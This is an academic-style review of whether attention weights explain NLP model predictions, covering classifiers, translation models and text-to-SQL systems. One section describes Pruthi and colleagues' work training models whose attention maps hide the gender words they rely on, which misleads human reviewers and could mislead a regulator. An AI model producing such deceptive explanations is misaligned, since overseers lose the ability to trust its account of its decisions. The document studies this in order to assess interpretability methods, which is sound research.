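Jain and Wallace established that a recurrent classifier's prediction often does not depend on the particular weights in its attention map, but not that the weights are meaningless. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights usually contain real information about which words matter for the task. They also found that datasets differ in how much the weights can change without affecting the prediction. They did not show that attention is a faithful explanation, and they cautioned anyone looking for a single true account of a model in its attention weights. In a 2020 summary of their paper on AIhub, *explaining machine learning models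 for natural language*, they warned against applying one answer to all models and encouraged researchers to test each task separately.

### Why low correlation does not show which method is wrong

Both sides had agreed on the correlation result, but later work challenged it. *Order in the Court* (2021) called Jain and Wallace's approach "agreement as evaluation" and questioned it. The objection, as stated in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), is that judging attention by its agreement with another method assumes that the other method is nearly ideal.

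In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five newer attribution methods on DistilBERT, a small transformer, and on a recurrent model like Jain and Wallace's. One method, LIME, repeatedly hides random words in a text and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The other four use gradients or compare the network's internal values with those for a neutral input.

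In DistilBERT, almost none of the methods agreed. On a dataset of paired questions, the correlation between LIME and DeepLIFT was 0.003. Two approximations of the same method, SHAP, had a correlation of 0.04 on SST. Attention's correlations with the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, which was not unusual among the methods compared. In one example, most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, such as "technically", yet the average rank correlation (τ) was 0.01. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention.

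Their results for the recurrent model, the kind that started the dispute, are less damaging to Jain and Wallace's argument. On IMDB and SST, the five other methods had correlations of 0.44 to 0.97 with one another, while attention's correlations with them were only 0.11 to 0.25. Shared gradient calculations explain some of the agreement among the five, but LIME uses no gradients and still agreed fairly well with the other four.

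Attention may still be right when it disagrees with the other measures of word importance, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "waste of time", and either would be enough for a negative label. Erasing only one changes nothing, so both get an erasure score near zero, although the model may have used both. Attention could be the better guide in this case. But if the encoder has spread the information that determines the label across every position, attention may concentrate on a word whose weight doesn't affect the prediction, and erasure would correctly show that the model does not need that word. The correlation between attention and erasure scores would be low in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the model works or experimenting on it.

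### From the 2022 survey to recent papers

By 2022, the debate had produced so many papers that Bibal and colleagues wrote a survey to connect them. They found that researchers in different areas often did not cite one another and tested different tasks and models, which made the results hard to combine.

Several papers support Jain and Wallace. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) shuffled the attention weights of recurrent models on more tasks and again saw little change in the predictions. They also found that a lot of attention went to punctuation. Bai and colleagues (2021) showed that a model can learn to attend to meaningless tokens. If researchers add the letters A, B and C to every text, the model may learn to treat one of them as a sign of a positive label, even though that letter also appears in every text with a different label.

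Other researchers have suggested that the answer depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) argued that attention over a single text works like a gate, controlling how much of each word gets through without comparing the word with anything else. They found that changing the weights did much more harm in translation and in tasks with two texts. If they are right, Jain and Wallace's two-label datasets were among those where attention was least likely to serve as an explanation.

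In their survey, Bibal and colleagues also report a philosophical objection by Grimsley and colleagues (2020), who argue that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the model. Bibal and colleagues leave the dispute unresolved. They regard how to evaluate faithfulness as an open problem and recommend more work on effective attention and on training attention to match human judgements.

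In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) applied a different measure to most of the original datasets. They grouped the encoder's vectors by attention rank, so that one group held the most attended vector from every text, the next group the second most attended, and so on. They then estimated each group's mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much the vectors reveal about the prediction. With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, the higher-ranked groups were consistently more informative, but the order became unreliable where the weights were nearly equal.

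This supports attention as an explanation, but it concerns averages over a whole dataset and cannot confirm the attention map of a single text. A vector can also be informative about the prediction without being necessary for it, as in the review where the vector at every position contains the verdict.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend attention more strongly. To answer the argument that many sets of weights give the same output, they propose "efficient attention", a version of Brunner and colleagues' effective attention in which the remaining weights still add up to 1. They report that original and adversarial weights that give the same prediction have the same efficient attention, and that replacing one text's efficient attention with another's changes the prediction.

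Naim and Asher also claim, wrongly, to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which would make it a true set of proportions. For three positions with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, whose value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, their method turns the weights into about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These add up to 1 and give the same output, but one is negative.

Another, more practical limit is that the method, like effective attention, generally leaves the weights for short texts unchanged. An average SST sentence has 19 words, so when two attention maps of such a sentence lead to the same label, the cause must lie in the layers after attention. Even where the method works, it justifies interpreting a corrected version of the weights, not the map that people usually publish.

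Papers from 2025 and 2026 still disagree about what the dispute showed. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, describes a consensus that attention maps provide at least *an* explanation. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) calls the question contested and recommends care. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), adversarial weights fundamentally undermine attention maps as causal explanations, though people still use the maps to find faults in models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also stresses that a model's output does not determine its attention weights.

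Some authors who use attention as an explanation now test it in their own model. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), about a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case, adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention can be one explanation among several. It then removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks whether the predictions change. This is much better than relying on the attention weights alone, if removing other sentences has a smaller effect.

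Attention weights are not guaranteed to be plausible explanations either. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) studied medical experts who classified research articles with the help of a model. They found the model's predicted probabilities helpful, but generally not its attention weights. The study was small and covered only one field.

Dangal and Shakya present their work on language models as a continuation of the debate. Besides adding attention to function words, they measured how quickly attention declines with distance. In GPT-2, a token 80 positions back received on average 92% less attention than a token 5 positions back, compared with 82% less in OPT-1.3B. The rate of decline did not predict how well a model could retrieve a name mentioned earlier. They conclude that average attention describes a model without determining what it does. But they averaged over all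 layers and heads, which could easily have obscured a few heads that do retrieve names.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and then removing heads to test them. They also point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect, so both will look unimportant unless the researcher removes them together.

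## Replacing attention weights in translation models

Jain and Wallace's finding that shuffling attention weights often leaves a text classifier's prediction unchanged is a poor guide to translation models. A translation model chooses each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a small disturbance can change its choice more easily than it can change a classifier's choice between two labels. But the translation model also uses the preceding words of the translation, which may determine the next word almost regardless of the attention weights.

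### What equal weights cost

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that attention works differently in translation models than in classifiers that process a single text. In such a classifier, the score of each position depends only on that position's annotation and on parameters fixed after training, which is why they compared attention to a gate. In a translation model, the score also depends on the decoder's state, so the same word can get a high weight at one step and a low one at the next. They concluded that the weights can explain the output in translation but not in single-text classification. The comparison with a gate does not establish this on its own, because a gate that shuts out a word also affects what the classifier can use.

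Their experiments provide better support. They gave every position an equal weight, either in a model trained with normal attention or in one trained with equal weights from the start. They also shuffled the weights of trained models. The table gives accuracy for the film reviews and BLEU for translation between English and German, all with recurrent models and additive attention.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal, new model | Equal, trained model | Shuffled, trained model |
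|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Multi30k (image descriptions) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Replacing the attention weights in a trained translation model with equal weights lowers its score by 29.4 points on Multi30k and 11.8 on News Commentary. A new model trained with equal weights recovers 19 of the lost points on Multi30k, so much of the loss there probably arose because the trained decoder had never received context vectors computed this way. On News Commentary, a new model recovers only about 3 points, so the decoder seems to need to select positions in those sentences.

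Vashishth and colleagues also found large losses in tasks with two input texts. On the sentence pairs of SNLI, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about chance level for three labels, even in a newly trained model. In their basic model for such tasks, the second sentence reaches the classifier only through the attention weights, so equal weights remove its influence. The loss therefore shows that the model needs both sentences, but not that the word with the highest weight explains the answer. The translation results do not have this problem, because the decoder's state also reaches the output directly.

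A low BLEU score does not show which words depended on the attention weights, because any wrong word the model produces enters the target prefix and can cause further errors.

### Changing the weights at one step

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by changing the weights one output step at a time. They trained a German-to-English LSTM with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and used it to translate a test set normally. At each step, they replaced the attention weights, kept the encoder's vectors and the target prefix the same, and checked whether the model still produced the same word. They restored the original weights before moving to the next step, so a changed word could not affect later ones.

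They tried three kinds of counterfactual weights:

- They shuffled the weights so that a different position had the highest one.
- They gave every position an equal weight.
- They removed the position with the highest weight, by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, and let the other positions share the total.

Moradi and colleagues give the example of the German sentence "und wir wollen dieses material für alle verfügbar machen", which means "and we want to make this material accessible to everyone". When the model produced "accessible", most of the attention weight was on "verfügbar", the German word for it. They then moved the weight, leaving none on "verfügbar" and the most on "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still produced "accessible". Like Jain and Wallace, they argue that two sets of weights that favor different words cannot both explain the same output. Wiegreffe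 and Pinter's reply applies here too.

Moradi and colleagues reported results separately for content words, which have a lexical meaning, and function words, which are mainly grammatical. The function words included punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, and made up 68% of the 139,465 output tokens. The table gives the percentage of each kind that stayed the same.

| Weights at that step | Function words | Content words |
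|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| Equal | 53% | 11% |
| Highest removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the above | 68% | 21% |
| Only the highest position, with a weight of 1 | 71% | 83% |
| Highest unchanged, the rest equal | 86% | 86% |
| Only the last encoder state | 20% | 2% |
| All zero | 9% | 0% |

For 68% of function words and 21% of content words, or about 53% of all tokens, at least one set of counterfactual attention weights left the output word unchanged. These are minimum figures, because a wider search might have found such weights for more words.

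Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention weights cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. That is fair for function words, but the results for content words are more favourable to attention. Removing the position with the highest weight changed 85% of content words, while keeping only that position preserved 83%. For most content words, the decoder therefore needed something from that position and little else from the source at that step.

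Function words depend more on the target prefix. The model still produced the end-of-sentence token with at least one counterfactual set of attention weights 94% of the time, compared with 87% for "of" and only 42% for "this". Moradi and colleagues therefore advise against using attention to find out why a model ended a translation too early.

The content words that survived most often include "bit" (88%), "course" (87%), "thank" (83%) and "states" (73%). These words belong to stock phrases such as "of course" and "United States", which a decoder can complete from the prefix. Frequent words also survived far more often than rare ones. The 20 content words with the most survivals, including "going", "people" and "know", survived about 55% of the time, compared with about 16% for all other content words, a rate calculated from the published totals.

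### What an unchanged word and a changed word can show

The decoder can produce the same word under new weights because the prefix determines it, but also because another position contains the same information. In the example, "alle" stands directly before "verfügbar", so its annotation probably contains some information about that word, and the decoder may have used it to translate "verfügbar". If so, the model has learned to translate "verfügbar" as "accessible", and the experiment shows only that it does not need the annotation at the position of "verfügbar" to do so. An unchanged output is therefore evidence against a claim about one dark cell, but not against a word-to-symbol mapping.

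When replacing attention weights changes a translated word, the change can also have more than one cause. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes between deletion, where replacing an internal value removes information the model needed, and spoofing, where the replacement inserts misleading information. Spoofing may lead the model to process the input as if it were a different one, or put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

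To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage. They tested this on attention heads and other components of GPT-2-small, in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros and 18% as much as values from another random input. Most of the apparent importance of these components was therefore due to the replacement values.

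The same effect would explain why shuffled weights changed more words than equal weights in Moradi and colleagues' experiment. Both methods discard the model's choice of position, but shuffling may put a weight of 0.9 on an irrelevant word, which Moradi and colleagues suggest biases the context vector towards a random position. If the decoder then translates "material" instead of "verfügbar", the change shows that the decoder uses its context vector, but not that it needed "verfügbar" to produce "accessible".

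The result for zero weights is even harder to interpret. Softmax cannot produce such weights, so the decoder had probably never received a context vector of zeros in training. The only words that stayed the same were commas, which Moradi and colleagues attribute to the decoder's strong ability to predict commas from the prefix. But the 9% of function words that stayed the same is about 8,500 tokens, and the translations contained 8,582 commas, so nearly every comma was unchanged. A decoder that used the prefix sensibly should also have produced some of the other predictable words, such as "of". A simpler explanation is that this decoder produces a comma at almost every step when its context vector is zero. If so, the 0% result for content words is weak evidence that they all depend on attention.

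### Training a model to depend on its attention

In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) turned the three counterfactual methods into a score. An output token passes if it changes under all three:

$$F = \frac{\text{output tokens that pass}}{\text{all output tokens}}$$

They then trained models to get a higher score. The score itself is no use for this, because a token either changes or does not, which gives training no gradient to follow. They used the probability of the original token instead. If $\hat{y}$ is the token the model produces with its own weights and $c'_k$ is the context vector under counterfactual method $k$, training minimises:

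$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, c'_k)$$

The added term falls as the original token becomes less probable under the altered weights. Removing the highest weight had the largest coefficient ($\lambda = 0.5$), followed by making the weights equal (0.375) and shuffling them (0.125). Using the new objective from the start of training worked poorly, because the model first had to learn to give correct translations a reasonable probability. Moradi and colleagues therefore trained a normal model first and added the term afterwards. The table compares the normal models with those trained with the added term. The BLEU scores are averages over three separately trained models.

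| Translation | Content words, F | Function words, F | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English, normal | 78% | 33% | 19.68 |
| Czech to English, added term | 89% | 82% | 20.40 |
| German to English, normal | 76% | 32% | 24.85 |
| German to English, added term | 89% | 86% | 25.21 |

The scores rose most for function words, and translation quality improved slightly. The normal models received the same kind of extra training, so the comparison is fair. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the added term stops the decoder from relying too much on the prefix. For example, the normal model translated "es ist alles hier" ("it's all here") as "it's all right", a common English phrase, and changing its attention weights made no difference. The new model translated it as "it's all here".

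Scores rise after such training partly because the added term rewards the same behaviour that the score measures. But the effect also carried over between tests. In the Czech models, training with shuffled weights alone raised the share of function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%. A decoder could still pass every test by becoming less certain whenever its context vector is unusual, without making more use of the right source word. The better BLEU scores suggest that this does not fully explain the results.

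Moradi and colleagues also tried making attention sharper by penalizing weights spread over many positions. This roughly halved the entropy, a measure of how spread out the weights are, but the score for Czech content words fell from 78% to 73%, and the German score stayed at 76%. The models with the highest scores had slightly more spread-out weights than the normal models. A decoder can ignore a context vector that comes mostly from one word as easily as one that mixes several, so a sharp attention map is not evidence that the output depends on it. Bibal and colleagues cite a similar result by Meister and colleagues (2021), who found that encouraging sparse attention generally lowers its correlation with other explanation methods.

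### Later tests on transformers and language models

These studies mostly used recurrent models with a single set of cross-attention weights. You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, trained transformers with fixed weights that depend only on a word's position. Fixing all the self-attention barely changed the English-to-German score, which was 30.3 BLEU against 30.0 for a normal transformer. When they fixed the cross-attention as well, the score dropped to 21.1. On eight translation tasks, the fully fixed models lost between 4.7 and 10.3 points. A single learned cross-attention head in the last decoder layer brought the English-to-German score back to about 28.

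The decoder evidently needs to choose source positions based on the words it is translating. You and colleagues trained each model with its fixed weights, so unfamiliar context vectors cannot explain the losses. However, a model can still translate fairly well, scoring 21.1, when its cross-attention maps contain no information about the words. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) also found cross-attention harder to alter than self-attention in the encoder. Injecting attribution scores into cross-attention rarely improved translation and often made it worse.

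Fixing every head can cause large losses even if some heads don't matter. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024), Mąka, Semerci and colleagues changed the weights of one head at a time. They studied pronouns such as "it", whose German translation depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. They set the weight between two chosen words to 1% or 99% and checked whether the model still ranked the translation with the right pronoun first.

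In a transformer with six layers, six cross-attention heads stood out for attending to the English pronoun as the model produced the German one. Changing the attention weight on the English pronoun affected accuracy in only two of these heads. The largest effect came from a decoder self-attention head that connects the pronoun to the noun in the German text already written. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when this head could hardly attend to the noun. These content-dependent choices therefore relied heavily on the target prefix, and a map of cross-attention would not show that reliance.

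*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, reports similar heads in current language models. One head of EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the source pronoun, but varying its attention weight on the pronoun from 1% to 99% did not significantly change accuracy. The group suggests that other heads do the same job.

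The rest of a network can also hide the effect of an intervention. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) warns that other components may compensate when researchers remove one, so a small change in the output can understate its importance. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the removal does not trigger a special response. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found 52 components that opposed the main signal in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal also weakened this opposition, which looks like repair. These experiments changed neurons and similar components, but the same caution applies to changing the weights of one attention head among many.

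### Predicates as content words

A query predicate such as `dbo_location` resembles a content word because its meaning normally comes from the question. One would therefore expect it to change in most of Moradi and colleagues' tests, and `sep_dot` and `brack_close` to stay the same, as commas do.

Templates can make this difference less clear. Suppose several templates each ask for one property of a named monument. Their queries are identical up to the predicate, so after `select var_x where brack_open dbr_Carew_Cross` the decoder has to get the predicate from the question. But if only one template begins its query with a particular operator, that operator determines the predicate, and the decoder would produce it with almost any attention weights, as it does "course" after "of".

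The predicate could also remain in the output because the question contains the same information twice, as with "where" and "located" in the monument templates. In that case, the model could still have learned a good mapping from the question's wording to the predicate.

A useful version of the test would therefore report predicates separately by how much the prefix narrows the choice. The most informative case would be a predicate that the prefix does not determine, and that changes when the highest weight is removed but stays the same when only the position with that weight remains. This would be good evidence that the position supplied what the decoder needed, though not that the information came from the word itself.

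## Training attention to hide or to show a known link

Researchers can influence a model's attention weights during training by adding a term that depends on those weights to the training objective. Some have used such a term to keep weight away from words that the output depends on, and others to move weight onto words that people had linked to the output. In both cases, the researchers know in advance which input words matter, so they can check whether the attention map highlights those words.

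### One extra term with two uses

A model learns by minimising a loss, a number that is high when its output is wrong. To influence attention, researchers add a term $\mathcal{R}$ that depends on the weights $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\alpha)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the extra term counts. Let $m$ be a list with a 1 for each chosen input word and a 0 for every other word. The total weight on the chosen words is then $\alpha^\top m$, and simple terms for hiding and showing a link are:

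$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{hide}} = -\log(1 - \alpha^\top m), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{show}} = -\log(\alpha^\top m)$$

In the invented row for `dbo_location`, "Where" has a weight of 0.563. If "Where" is the chosen word, the hiding term is 0.83, and it falls to 0.01 when the weight drops to 0.01. The showing term is 0.57, and it approaches 0 as the weight approaches 1.

Neither term measures how the decoder uses the context vector, so a model can reduce either one without changing which words determine its output. The faithfulness objective of Moradi and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the probability of the output when the attention weights are altered.

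### Models that hide the words they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) applied the hiding term to words that a model needs for high accuracy. In one task, the model reads a short biography and classifies the person as a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that words such as "Ms." and "he" would help, and then penalised attention to those words. In the other tasks, the model identifies a person's gender, judges a film review with an unrelated sentence attached, or predicts from a reference letter whether a university admitted a student.

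With a bidirectional LSTM, the penalty reduced the weight on gender words in the surgeon task from 50.3% to less than 0.01%. Accuracy was 96.7% with the penalty, 96.4% without it, and 93.3% for a model that never saw the gender words. In the gender task, where the pronouns determine the label, the weight on them fell from 96.8% to almost zero and accuracy stayed at 100%. But on the film reviews, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, while the larger BERT model stayed at about 90%.

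People can disagree about which words of a review matter, so Pruthi and colleagues also used three artificial tasks in which it is certain which input symbol each output symbol comes from. The inputs are random sequences of up to 32 symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. In the copying task, "a b c d" stays "a b c d". In the reversing task it becomes "d c b a", and in the flipping task, which swaps the two symbols in each successive pair, it becomes "b a d c". Because the symbols are random, the output so far gives little information about the next symbol, so the model has to get it from the input.

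The models had a recurrent encoder and decoder with dot-product attention, and were trained on 100,000 sequences per task. For each output symbol, the penalty applied to the input position that the symbol came from. A fourth task was translating image descriptions from English to German, where links from fast-align were used as the true sources. The table gives the percentage of correct symbols, or the BLEU score for translation, with the percentage of attention weight on the true source in brackets.

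| Task | Normal attention | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 1 | Equal weights | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 100.0 (94.5) | 99.9 (24.4) | 99.8 (0.03) | 97.8 (5.2) | 96.4 (0) |
| Copying | 99.9 (98.8) | 100.0 (27.3) | 92.9 (0.02) | 93.8 (5.2) | 84.1 (0) |
| Reversing | 100.0 (94.1) | 100.0 (27.6) | 99.8 (0.01) | 88.1 (4.7) | 84.1 (0) |
| English to German | 24.4 (20.6) | 23.7 (7.0) | 20.6 (1.1) | 18.5 (5.9) | 14.9 (0) |

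On the flipping and reversing tasks, the model with the strong penalty got 99.8% of the symbols right while giving the true sources almost no attention weight. A pale cell in an attention map is therefore not evidence that the model has failed to learn a link.

Hiding the links lowered performance in the other two tasks. Accuracy in copying fell to 92.9%, slightly below that of the model with equal weights. In translation, the strong penalty lowered the BLEU score by 3.8 points. The normal translation model had only about a fifth of its attention weight on the linked words, so there was less weight to hide.

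### How the information reached the output

In recurrent models, the encoder can move information to a neighbouring position before attention applies. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention weights on the pronouns to zero after training. The LSTM still identified the gender correctly in over 99% of biographies. A simpler model, whose attention applies directly to separate word vectors, fell to about 50%.

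That simpler model had used another route. The pronouns' vectors had grown much longer during training, so before the test the model had 99.2% accuracy with only 0.8% of its attention weight on them. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, which multiplies the weight by the vector's length, would reveal the pronouns' contribution. It would not reveal the LSTM's route, because there the information comes from another position.

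In the artificial tasks, the route depended on the random starting point of training. Some maps were off by one or two positions, while others put all the weight on the encoder's first state. A careful reader might work out the true links from a regular shift of one position, but not from a map with all its weight on one state.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the altered maps mislead people. Three graduate students looked at biographies with words highlighted according to the attention weights and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with normal attention and for none with the penalty. They also rated how well the highlights captured the factors behind the predictions on a scale from 1 to 4, giving the normal maps 3.00 and the altered ones 2.67. Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored 1.00, because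 most of the weight fell on a single uninformative word.

The study was very small and could not establish which individual predictions had depended on gender. A model without gender words was right 93.3% of the time, so many predictions may not have needed them. But the altered models did use gender to some extent, and their attention maps did not lead the students to suspect it.

### The reply that ordinary training has no penalty

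A defender of attention maps can reply that nobody trains a query model to hide its links. Pruthi and colleagues partly accept this, writing that any insight from attention weights would depend on knowing the training objective. If the objective is known and ordinary, their experiment shows that the architecture allows attention to hide a link, but not how often this happens.

Attention that misses the right word may not be rare, however. Ordinary training does not reward weight on the right word, and Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English model, whose links were off by one position, was trained without any penalty on its attention. The reply also fails when the person who trained the model has a reason to mislead. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of a company that shows attention maps to a regulator as proof that its hiring software ignores gender.

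### Training one head to align words

Translation researchers have used a loss term with the opposite aim since about 2016, when several groups trained the attention of recurrent models to match links from statistical alignment tools. According to Garg and colleagues, this improved translation considerably when training data were scarce, but only modestly when there were millions of sentence pairs.

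Garg and colleagues applied the idea to a transformer. They picked one head in the second-to-last decoder layer and trained its weights $A_{ij}$ to match a target distribution $G_{ij}$, which divides the weight for each output word $i$ equally among the source words linked to it:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} G_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

Here $I$ and $J$ are the lengths of the translation and the source sentence. The best coefficient was $\lambda = 0.05$. The target links came either from the averaged attention of an ordinary transformer or from GIZA++. The table shows the alignment error rate (AER, in per cent) and the BLEU score of a large model trained on 5.2 million sentence pairs.

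| Training | AER, German to English | BLEU | AER, English to German | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (layer average) | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.5 | 28.7 |
| One head trained on links | 31.1 | 33.1 | 32.2 | 28.5 |
| Same, with the whole translation visible | 21.2 | 33.2 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Same, with links from GIZA++ | 17.5 | 33.1 | 19.8 | 28.8 |

The error rate fell by almost 50 points, but the BLEU scores hardly changed. Garg and colleagues trained only one head so that the model could either use that head's output or rely more on the other heads. We can't tell from the table which it did. If the model didn't use that head's output, the head's attention map would be an accurate word alignment but wouldn't explain the translation.

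For the two best versions, Garg and colleagues ran the decoder twice in training, once normally for the translation loss and once with the whole translation visible for the alignment loss. The good alignments come from the second pass. Its weights already take account of the word being aligned, so they cannot have led the model to choose that word.

Chen and colleagues attached a separate alignment module to a trained transformer whose parameters they kept fixed. The module computes attention weights but has no value vectors, so it cannot influence the translation. It still produced some of the most accurate alignments for a transformer. After merging the alignments from both translation directions, its error rate on German and English was 15.4%, compared with 16.0% for Garg and colleagues' best model in the same comparison.

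### Marked links between questions and SQL queries

The same method requires people to mark the links when the output is a query. Shi, Zhao and colleagues introduced a dataset with such links, SQUALL, in *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*. It contains 11,276 questions about Wikipedia tables, each with a hand-written SQL query and links between parts of the question and parts of the query. In "Who has the highest rank?", for example, "the highest" is linked to `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT 1`, which sort the rows and keep the top one.

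The annotators linked "how long" to several different expressions, including a count and the difference between a maximum and a minimum, so the links do not form a simple dictionary. They linked about half of all question words to something in the query.

Shi and colleagues used a recurrent model with attention in two places. In the encoder, attention connects question words with table columns before the model generates any SQL. In the decoder, attention connects each SQL token with question words. The extra term is half the squared distance between the model's weights and the human links. The table gives percentages on development questions. The last two columns give recall, the share of human links that the attention weights recovered.

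| Extra training | Exact query | Right answer | Recall, question to columns | Recall, SQL to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 56.9 | 26.1 | 33.2 |
| Decoder attention | 39.4 | 58.6 | 55.5 | 86.6 |
| Encoder attention | 41.3 | 60.7 | 64.8 | 35.6 |
| Both, plus column prediction | 42.2 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 86.2 |

Column prediction is a separate task in which the model names the column that a question word refers to. The full method raised the share of correct answers on the test questions from 46.6% to 49.7%.

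Training the decoder's attention more than doubled its recall of human links, but right answers rose by only 1.7 points. Most of the links missing from the ordinary attention map were evidently not limiting the model's accuracy. But the same training also doubled recall in the encoder's attention, which it did not target. This suggests that it changed how the model relates words to columns, not just the decoder's attention map. Shi and colleagues found this surprising and cautioned that attention weights are not meant for direct human interpretation.

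They also replaced the weights with the human links in both training and testing. This raised the share of exact queries from 37.8% to 61.7%. The annotators could see the correct query, so their links also reveal which columns it needs, and this probably accounts for part of the gain. The result still shows that a model can depend heavily on its attention weights when they carry information it cannot get elsewhere.

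With links made automatically by comparing column names with the question, the model answered 59.6% of questions correctly, achieving more than half of the full gain. The human links helped mainly where the question's wording differed from the column name. For "What was the only show that ran on the channel star one?", the model without extra training chose the column "Co-Star", while the full model correctly chose "Serial Name".

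Shi and colleagues also left one query template at a time out of training and tested the model on it. Adding supervised attention and column prediction raised the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten most common templates, from 44.8% to 57.3%. This is the paper's best evidence for a mapping that carries over to new kinds of query, though the test cannot separate the effects of the two additions.

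### Links recovered by erasing words

Links labeled by people are expensive, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained without them in *Awakening Latent Grounding from Pretrained Language Models for Semantic Parsing*. They first trained BERT to predict which columns a question's SQL query mentions. Then they replaced one question word at a time with an "unknown" token to compute erasure scores for each correct column. Finally, they trained a small attention-like module on these scores.

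They compared the resulting links with human annotations on SQUALL (9,030 training questions) and Spider-L (7,000), a version of the Spider benchmark with marked links. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for links to columns.

| Method | SQUALL | Spider-L |
|---|---|---|
| Matching names by spelling | 59.4 | 65.1 |
| Comparing BERT's vectors directly | 15.7 | 10.8 |
| Training on erasure scores | 69.0 | 82.5 |
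| Training on human links | 75.8 | 82.3 |

The method did as well as human supervision on Spider-L and somewhat worse on SQUALL. About a fifth of the SQUALL errors that Liu and colleagues examined were reasonable links that the annotators had not marked. The method scored only 40% on SQUALL when a randomly initialised network replaced BERT, so most of the knowledge came from BERT's earlier training.

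They applied the same method to SPARQL data, training a model on 2,974 questions to link words to entities in a knowledge base. The model reached 74.5%, compared with 87.4% for the best system trained on marked links.

Liu and colleagues then added the links to the input of existing SQL systems. On Spider, the score for correct queries rose from 61.0% to 70.8% with a large BERT model. On SQUALL's test questions, right answers rose from 51.8% to 53.8%, close to the 54.1% that Shi and colleagues achieved with BERT and human-labeled links.

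The erasure scores themselves matched the human links poorly. Most were small and close together, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the module learned to strengthen subtle differences. The weights trained on these scores looked more sensible to people, but they are not necessarily a more accurate account of what the column predictor used.

### Recent systems that choose columns

*JOLT-SQL* (2025) controls attention with a mask instead of an extra loss term on the weights. During training, the mask lets the SQL tokens attend only to the columns and tables that the correct query needs, plus a few wrong ones for robustness. A mask is stricter than a penalty because a blocked position has a weight of exactly zero, so a larger value vector cannot compensate.

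Song and colleagues used a version of the showing term to train one attention head in the last layer of a language model to rank columns. With that term alone, a few easy columns took nearly all the attention weight, so they added a minimum share for every column the query needs. The trained attention also ranked columns better than untrained attention on a third benchmark, Spider2-SQLite, for which the model had no training examples.

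The gains in query accuracy were smaller. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote SQL using only the selected columns, it got 69.1% of the BIRD questions right with trained attention and 67.2% with untrained attention. On Spider2-SQLite the figures were 17.0% and 13.3%, and on Spider they were almost equal. The attention weights affect the query because the model that writes the SQL receives only the columns the ranking selected, but they do not explain how it chooses among those columns.

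### Faithful or only plausible

Training attention to match human-annotated links makes it more plausible almost by definition, and doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports this for supervised attention and treats faithfulness as a separate question.

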